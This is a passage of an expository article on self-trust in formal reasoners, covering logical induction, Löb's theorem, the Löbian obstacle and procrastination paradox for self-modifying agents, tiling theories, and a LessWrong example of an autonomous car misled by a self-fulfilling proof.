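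For Peano Arithmetic, however, the probability of the general consistency statement, ¬□⊥, converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. The limit is below 1 because the theory U is consistent, even though it proves its own inconsistency, and an inductor always leaves some probability for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the prover never produces evidence against non-standard numbers. In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed requiring a reasoner to become certain of a general claim after seeing enough of its instances, but no computable method whose probabilities become coherent in the limit can always do this. The inductor therefore resembles Artemov's reasoner, which could prove each case of its consistency without being able to conclude that it was consistent.

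### Trusting tomorrow's probabilities

Let f(n) be some day later than n, where a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), and let Eₙ be the reasoner's expected value on day n. For sentences φₙ that a program can write out in polynomial time, the difference

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ))

approaches 0. In the long run, then, the reasoner does not expect its later self to be more confident of φₙ, or less, than it is now. If it knew that it would be 90% sure next month, it would be about 90% sure already.

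The theorem on self-trust is stronger. Choose positive margins δₙ and probabilities pₙ that a program can produce, as before. Let wₙ be 0 if the later probability P_f(n)(φₙ) is pₙ or less, and 1 if it is pₙ + δₙ or more, with a straight line in between. Count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

lim inf [Eₙ(φₙ · wₙ) − pₙ · Eₙ(wₙ)] ≥ 0.

The expression in brackets may be negative on any particular day, but it falls below 0 by more than any fixed amount on only finitely many days. Dividing by Eₙ(wₙ) gives roughly "if I am going to give φ a probability above p, then φ is at least p likely", a probabilistic analogue of the soundness principle.

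Dividing by the expected value of wₙ magnifies the error when that value is small, so the theorem guarantees little about later opinions that the reasoner thinks it is very unlikely to have. Suppose pₙ is 0.95 and the bracketed expression may be as low as −0.01. If the reasoner gives wₙ an expected value of 0.1, then Eₙ(φₙ · wₙ) is at least 0.085, and the reasoner's probability for φₙ, given that it will later be so confident, is at least 0.85. If the expected value of wₙ is only 0.01, the same error allows that probability to be 0.

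As with Löb's theorem, we can substitute ⊥ for φₙ. The first term then approaches 0, so for any fixed positive p the expected value of wₙ must approach 0 too. The inductor becomes confident that on day f(n) it will not give a contradiction a probability of more than, say, 1%. A consistent type G reasoner cannot have similar confidence about its proofs in general. But the inductor's belief concerns a single later day, so it is closer to a finite consistency statement than to ¬□⊥.

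The weight wₙ has to rise gradually because of sentences like λ. Let μₙ be equivalent to "P_f(n)(μₙ) < 0.8", where f(n) is the later day. If the later probability is 0.8 or more, μₙ is false, so the inductor correctly gives μₙ a probability near 0 conditional on that case, while a sharp version of self-trust would require at least 0.8. But conditional only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.8, it gives μₙ a probability of about 0.8. The inductor therefore defers to its later probabilities except where it can tell that a paradox will make them wrong.

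### How much of this a bounded reasoner can use

The guarantees hold in the long run, and a reasoner cannot in general compute how long that is. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and error ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then search in parallel for a proof of φ and for an ε whose computed day is followed by a price of at most 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 1, so the second search succeeds. This would decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do. The guarantees therefore don't establish whether a logical inductor's beliefs about its own beliefs become accurate by day 1,000 or only by day 10¹⁰⁰.

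The published algorithm would be too slow to reach day 1,000. The traders run in polynomial time, but the inductor has to keep each trader within its budget in every plausible world, and 300 unrelated sentences already allow 2³⁰⁰ worlds, or about 10⁹⁰. It also cannot prioritize important questions. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method of prediction, which inspired practical methods that combine many predictors.

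In these results, the contradictions depend on sharp thresholds. A bounded reasoner can avoid the paradox of λ, and loses little, if it rounds its probabilities and doesn't insist on knowing which side of a threshold it is on when it is very close. It can also use partial confidence when it has no proof, which a reasoner limited to proofs can't do. FairBot, for example, either finds a proof within its budget that its opponent will cooperate or doesn't. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points to logical induction as a precise way for a program in FairBot's position to assign a probability to its opponent cooperating, and to revise it while proofs are still coming in.

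The criterion also leaves some beliefs about oneself undetermined. Let σₙ be equivalent to "Pₙ(σₙ) > 0.5". A price near $1 makes σₙ true and a price near $0 makes it false, and no trader can profit from either. Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, is determined, because Löb's theorem makes it provable. The premise "if I believe p, then p" had two stable expansions for the same reason that σₙ has two good prices. Konolige ruled out the self-supporting expansion, but logical induction has no such rule. *What comes with cheap math*, a post about work in progress with Anson Berns, asks when one logical inductor can justifiably trust another, using a criterion adapted from the paper *Deference Done Better*. The post lists self-fulfilling prophecies among the problems the approach still ignores, and reports several large gaps between results as first described and what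 the computer-checked proofs established.

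## Agents that must rely on their own reasoning

An agent has to trust reasoning in advance when its plans depend on future proofs, such as those written by its later self or by another agent it is about to build.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a delivery robot acts only on proof. Its goal G is that no parcel is ever damaged, and it performs an action b only if its theory T proves b → G, "if I do b, no parcel is ever damaged". It is considering replacing itself with a faster robot, its successor, which will follow the same rule with a theory T′. The robot can't list the successor's actions in advance, since a robot that could work them all out would hardly need a faster one. So it has to argue in general terms:

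1. The successor will do b only if T′ proves b → G.
2. For every b, if T′ proves b → G, then b → G is true.
3. So whatever the successor does, no parcel is ever damaged.

Line 1 follows from the successor's code. Line 2 is the soundness principle for T′, restricted to sentences of the form b → G. If T′ is T itself, then by Löb's theorem T can prove line 2 only if it already proves b → G for every action b, including throwing the parcels in the river. A robot that cannot prove b → G for that action therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It also cannot approve staying as it is if it has to justify tomorrow's actions in the same way.

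Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors like itself. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, they showed that one agent can trust another's reasoning only if the other uses a strictly weaker reasoning system.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, find the same obstacle in an agent that compares options. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, may propose another action along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if it verifies the proof. The proposed action may be to rewrite the agent's own code. If the agent fully trusted a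 successor with the same theory, Löb's theorem would let it prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default. The agent could therefore prove that an arbitrary default is the worst possible policy, which is absurd.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. It runs into this obstacle too, and Fallenstein and Soares point out a second difficulty. The machine's default is to continue as a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. So it cannot rule out that its future self might find a contradiction, use that contradiction to "verify" some policy, and happen to pick the best policy. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing as it is.

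### Successors that get weaker

The simplest remedy is to start with a strong theory and give each successor a weaker one. Let Z₀ be ZFC, and let each Zₙ₊₁ be Zₙ plus uniform reflection for Zₙ, the principle "for every x, if Zₙ proves φ(x), then φ(x)". A robot that uses Z₇ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses Z₆, that successor can approve one that uses Z₅, and so on. Each successor loses some theorems, such as the consistency of Z₆, which Z₇ proves and Z₆ does not. After seven rewrites, the robot uses ZFC. It can still prove that particular actions are safe, but it can no longer use this argument to approve a successor.

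All these theories are consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Mathematicians commonly use this assumption about very large infinite sets to show that ZFC itself is consistent. So the designer can start much higher than 7. But the number falls quickly in this model, because leaving the code alone also counts as choosing the next version. A robot that makes one decision a second and starts with Z₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ reaches ZFC in under twelve days. Starting at an infinite ordinal only postpones the choice of a number, since every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

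The argument also depends on facts about the world, for instance that the hand-over will work and that the successor's default is no worse than the robot's own. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) shows that environments modelled as causal graphs with a particular structure meet conditions of this kind.

### The button that nobody presses

It is risky to give the robot the soundness principle for its own theory as an axiom and hope that it never finds the resulting contradiction. Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox, a story that needs no formal logic, to show what could go wrong.

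An agent wants a certain button to be pressed and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation a moment later. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I do nothing now. A moment from now, I will either press the button or do nothing again.
2. If I press it then, the button gets pressed.
3. If I do nothing then, it will be because I have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway.
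4. My arguments are reliable, so in that case too the button will get pressed.
5. Either way it gets pressed, so I can do nothing now.

The agent does nothing. A moment later it goes through the same five lines, and it never presses the button.

The mistake is in line 4, although the trust it expresses looks modest. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove line 4, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Any remedy for the obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

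The paradox arises only when a task has no deadline and waiting has no disadvantage. If the button has to be pressed by noon, the last version of the agent before noon has no later self to rely on, so it presses the button, and each earlier version was right to wait. If waiting is even slightly worse than acting now, perhaps because the later self might malfunction, the agent has a reason to press the button now. Few real tasks are exactly like the one in the paradox, but a designer who has a deadline in mind and leaves it out of the goal has created one.

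### Chains that never end

The chain from Z₇ ends because the numbers run out. A chain numbered upward would never end, with T₀ proving T₁ sound, T₁ proving T₂ sound, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built consistent theories like this. But Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that all theories in any such chain have only non-standard models, so they must all be wrong about the ordinary numbers.

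The paradox shows why. Let agent i press the button unless Tᵢ proves that some agent after i will press it.

1. Tᵢ reasons about agent i + 1. If that agent does not press, then Tᵢ₊₁ proves that some later agent will.
2. Tᵢ believes that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, so in that case some later agent will press.
3. So Tᵢ proves that some agent after i presses the button.
4. This holds for every i, so no agent presses it, and what each theory proved is false.

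In a non-standard model, an agent with a non-standard number presses the button after infinitely many agents with standard numbers have declined to. The theories are consistent, but a robot should not rely on them to get a button pressed.

A chain can avoid this by trusting less. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work with Paul Christiano that produces one. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and let

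Wₙ = Peano Arithmetic + (ψ(n) → Con(Wₙ₊₁)).

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and Peano Arithmetic can confirm each case by checking the number. So W₀ proves that W₁ is consistent, W₁ proves that W₂ is, and so on without end. It isn't obvious that theories like this can be consistent, but the proof is short:

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a first n for which ψ(n) is false.
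2. The extra axiom of that Wₙ is idle, so Wₙ proves just what Peano Arithmetic proves. Wₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to Peano Arithmetic plus its consistency statement, and each step back to W₀ adds one more consistency statement. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent.
3. So ZFC proves "if I am inconsistent, W₀ is consistent", and therefore also "if W₀ is inconsistent, I am consistent".
4. Now suppose W₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

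So W₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The other theories are too, because if Wₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Wₙ would prove both that Wₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it isn't. Since each Wₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axioms are all true, and the theories prove only truths.

Like the reasoner S, which believes that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, a robot that uses Wₙ can trust the next theory in the chain about every statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check". "No parcel is ever damaged" has this form if a computer could in principle simulate the robot's surroundings, and Fallenstein's own example is "do not destroy the world". "The button is pressed at some time" does not have this form. So these robots can hand over a safety goal forever, but they cannot use the chain to justify putting off a task. The later theories are weaker, but from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic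 ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, so by this measure they do not keep losing strength as the theories in the chain from Z₇ did.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this to agents that maximize a total reward in which later rewards count for less and the weights have a finite sum. The rewards after some late moment can then add only a little to the total, however long the future is. The claim "this action does at least as well as my default" therefore becomes a claim about all finite stretches of time, which a computer could check one by one. This covers many goals. It also removes the procrastination paradox, because pressing the button later is worth less than pressing it now.

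### One theory with a counter

The W-chain still gives each generation a different theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also consider a remedy called parametric polymorphism, in which all generations share one theory that contains an unspecified number. In a simple version, we add to Peano Arithmetic a new constant κ, and for each formula φ the axiom

κ > 0 → for every x, if this theory proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1).

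So in this theory, one can infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable, but only after reducing κ by 1. This is consistent because every theorem is true whichever whole number κ stands for, which can be shown by induction. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If they are true when κ is n, then every theorem is true when κ is n, which is all it takes for the axioms to be true when κ is n + 1.

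Suppose the robot and its successor each act only if this theory proves that their action will keep the parcels safe for κ hours. If the successor proves this about its action, the robot can conclude that the parcels will be safe for κ − 1 hours after the hand-over. If the hand-over takes an hour and is safe, the parcels are safe for κ hours in total, so the robot can approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on. Because the theorem is true for every value of κ, the parcels are safe for any number of hours.

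In the button example, the counter decreases each time an agent puts off the task. If the successor has proved "if κ > 4, the button gets pressed", the robot can conclude only "if κ > 5, the button gets pressed". An agent that starts with an allowance of 5 can therefore put the task off a few times before it has to press the button.

The robot can hand over forever, but its theory can prove itself consistent only on the assumption that κ > 0, which it can't prove. If we replace κ with 0 throughout a proof, every new axiom becomes trivial, so the theory proves nothing about ordinary numbers that Peano Arithmetic doesn't already prove.

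### Trust without proof

Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and a logical inductor roughly defers to its own later probabilities. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the 2013 probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues, whose reasoner knows its own probabilities to within an arbitrarily small error, still falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same way as systems that rely on proof.

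*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. The agents use updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance, fixing an action for every possible observation. If the world rewards only outward behaviour, a policy that includes self-modification is exactly as good as one that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later self to trust. They want to respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff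 called the Vingean principle, that a theory of trust must allow for successors whose actions the agent cannot predict.

The other version chooses one action at a time and can fall into traps. Suppose an agent will choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing if the choices differ. If it is 80% confident that its other self chooses red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it chooses red. It would be better off if it were modified to always choose green. To prove that this version tiles, Demski and colleagues first assume that such traps don't arise. They admit that this amounts to the agent making a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

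One assumption that could make the agent reason more realistically about its later choices is Faith in Joint Argmax. It says roughly that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to its own later calculation as by fixing that choice now. An agent rarely knows its later calculations that well, so *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the assumption to be slightly wrong, and finds that the conclusion can then be wrong by the same amount. If the assumption is off by 0.01 units of utility, the agent may prefer a self-modification by up to 0.01. For the agent to tile in the long run, the error must shrink to 0 as the agent learns, and must do so uniformly across all the later situations that its modifications could affect.

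This faith serves much the same purpose as the soundness principle did for proof-based agents. It improves on that principle because an agent can have it approximately and come closer to it through experience. But nobody has yet shown that a realistic agent's errors would shrink in the way the theorem requires.

### The unreliable autonomous car

Trusting one's own proofs can also lead to a bad choice when there is no successor and no delay. *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car*, a post on LessWrong, tells of a car that can take a fast route, arriving at 1pm, or a slow one, arriving at 2pm. The car has an accurate map and an accurate description of its own program, which works like this:

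1. For each way of assigning an arrival time of 1pm, 2pm or 3pm to each route, write the sentence "if I take the fast route, I arrive at such a time, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at such a time". This gives nine sentences.
2. Shuffle them.
3. Take the sentences in order, and search for a proof of each one with up to a million characters.
4. As soon as a proof turns up, take the route with the earlier time in that sentence.

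By chance, the first sentence, p, is "if I take the fast route, I arrive at 3pm, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at 2pm". The car reasons that if p had a proof, its program would find the proof and take the slow route, because 2pm is earlier than 3pm. It would arrive at 2pm, so the second half of p would be true. It would not take the fast route, so the first half would also be true, since in ordinary logic an "if ... then" sentence is true when its "if" part is false. The car has now shown that if p has a proof, p is true. By Löb's theorem it can then prove p, and it takes the slow route.

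Nobody gave this car a rule that whatever it proves is true. One commenter objected that the program in effect contained such a rule, but the author correctly replied that the car derives the principle for this one sentence from facts about its own program. This makes the case more worrying, because a designer can't prevent such cases by leaving the rule out.

The car doesn't end up with a false belief either, because it never takes the fast route, which makes p true. Some commenters blame the "if", which in logic doesn't mean what it means when a passenger asks "what if we took the fast route?". This difference in meaning is a large part of the problem. If the shuffle had put the accurate sentence first, "1pm by the fast route and 2pm by the slow one", the car would have proved it straight from the map and taken the fast route. The author points out that a more detailed self-model would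 not have helped, because the car already predicts its own behaviour correctly.

The commenter JBlack found a mistake in the first version of the story, where the car searched for a proof that the sentence was *consistent* with its model of the world. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent car would never find such a proof, and the author corrected the program. JBlack also argued that Löb's theorem cannot apply to the car, because the theorem requires a system closed under deduction, with proofs of any length, and this car only considers proofs of up to a million characters. The author conceded that the bounded case is "more finicky" and pointed to Critch's paper without discussing it.

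Both have a point. Löb's original theorem doesn't apply to proofs of limited length, so the car would need Critch's version. That version requires one proof, covering every limit k, that if p has a proof of at most k characters, then p is true. The car has such a proof, because its argument from its own program is the same whatever the limit. So for every limit above some threshold, the car proves p and takes the slow route. Rough estimates of the threshold for two FairBots, the programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, ranged from 80,000 to 400 million symbols, so a million characters may or may not be enough. If it is too few, the car should fail to prove p, move down the list and reach the accurate sentence, whose proof needs only the map. The cap would then save the passenger, but only because it left the car too little room to finish a valid argument.

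Recent work treats sentences like p as a general hazard. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a "self-endorsement hazard", which arises when a system can prove "if I endorse this claim, it is true". By Löb's theorem the system will endorse the claim, so someone could exploit it by choosing a risky claim that becomes true once endorsed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Löb's theorem to settle such self-fulfilling hypotheses for programs that read each other's code, including some cases that Critch and colleagues had left open. For two FairBots, the self-fulfilling sentence is "we both cooperate", and both benefit from proving it. The same mechanism is at work in the car and the FairBots, and whether it helps depends on which self-fulfilling sentence the program happens to examine.

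### Does an agent need the proof?

People manage without proving that their own reasoning is sound, so perhaps the obstacle only affects agents forbidden to act without a proof. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* makes a practical case for this view. If agent A builds agent B to produce proofs in a logic L, and A accepts only valid proofs in L, then B's beliefs don't matter. B could even use an inconsistent theory to find its proofs. So A can give the hard work to a more powerful machine and still rely on the results.

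This is correct, and the untrusted suggester of Fallenstein and Soares works the same way. It requires A to be there when the proofs arrive. In replies to the post, Demski says the difficulty is in trusting proofs *before* one sees them. An agent that could simulate its future self step by step would find no particular step to reject. An agent gets stuck when it has to approve reasoning it cannot foresee, which happens when A is about to switch itself off and leave B in charge.

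A designer can avoid this situation by never letting the agent replace its proof checker. The agent may improve everything else, including its search for proofs, but the same checker examines every result. The designer trusts the checker for their own reasons, so the agent doesn't need to judge it. However, the agent can never adopt a better logic, even if it discovers one.

A bolder designer could give the agent a permission: "you may hand over to any successor that uses your theory and has this same permission". The agent then relies on its reasoning tacitly, which avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because a permission is not a belief. But an agent that does nothing also hands over to a successor, its later self, with the same theory and the same permission, so it may leave the button to its later self forever.

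The objection therefore succeeds against the Löbian obstacle, which limits what an agent can prove, but not against the procrastination paradox. The paradox affects any agent that trusts its later self enough to wait, whether that trust comes from a proof, a probability estimate or a rule in its program.

### Budgets, levels and deadlines

Some of the remedies are simple. The car goes wrong because its program chooses an action by searching for proofs of sentences about that same choice. The post suggests estimating the arrival time for each route from distance and traffic and comparing the estimates, so that the program never has to reason about which route it will take. The procrastinating agent needs a deadline, a penalty for delay, or a counter like κ, any of which makes passing the task on different from completing it.

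Where an agent does need beliefs about its own reliability, each belief should specify the level of the theory it is about. A robot whose theory is Z₇ can believe "Z₆ is sound" and act on it, but believing "my own theory is sound" would make it inconsistent. If the robot's records don't identify which theory a claim is about, a later version that reads them may mistake the first belief for the second.

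A budget can serve the same purpose as a level. Suppose the successor uses the robot's own theory T but acts only on proofs of at most n symbols. The method that Pudlák used for finite consistency statements also yields a proof in T that whatever T proves about the goal within n symbols is true. The length of this proof is polynomial in n, so a robot with a large enough budget can approve a successor that has the same theory and a smaller budget. How fast the budgets shrink depends on the polynomial. If the proof takes 10n symbols, a robot with a budget of 10¹² can approve a successor with 10¹¹, and after ten generations the budget is 100. If it takes n² symbols, the budget falls from 10¹² to 10⁶, then to 1,000, and then to 31.

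*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that accept a modification only after verifying that it is an improvement. Self-reference leaves a gap between the verifier's score and real improvement, and a better score does not close it. The gap closes only if the designer limits the computation, so that the agent evaluates each modification within fixed bounds and chooses from a finite list of proposals. The agent can then check each proposal directly, but it may have to reject a good modification because the evidence for it does not fit within the bounds.
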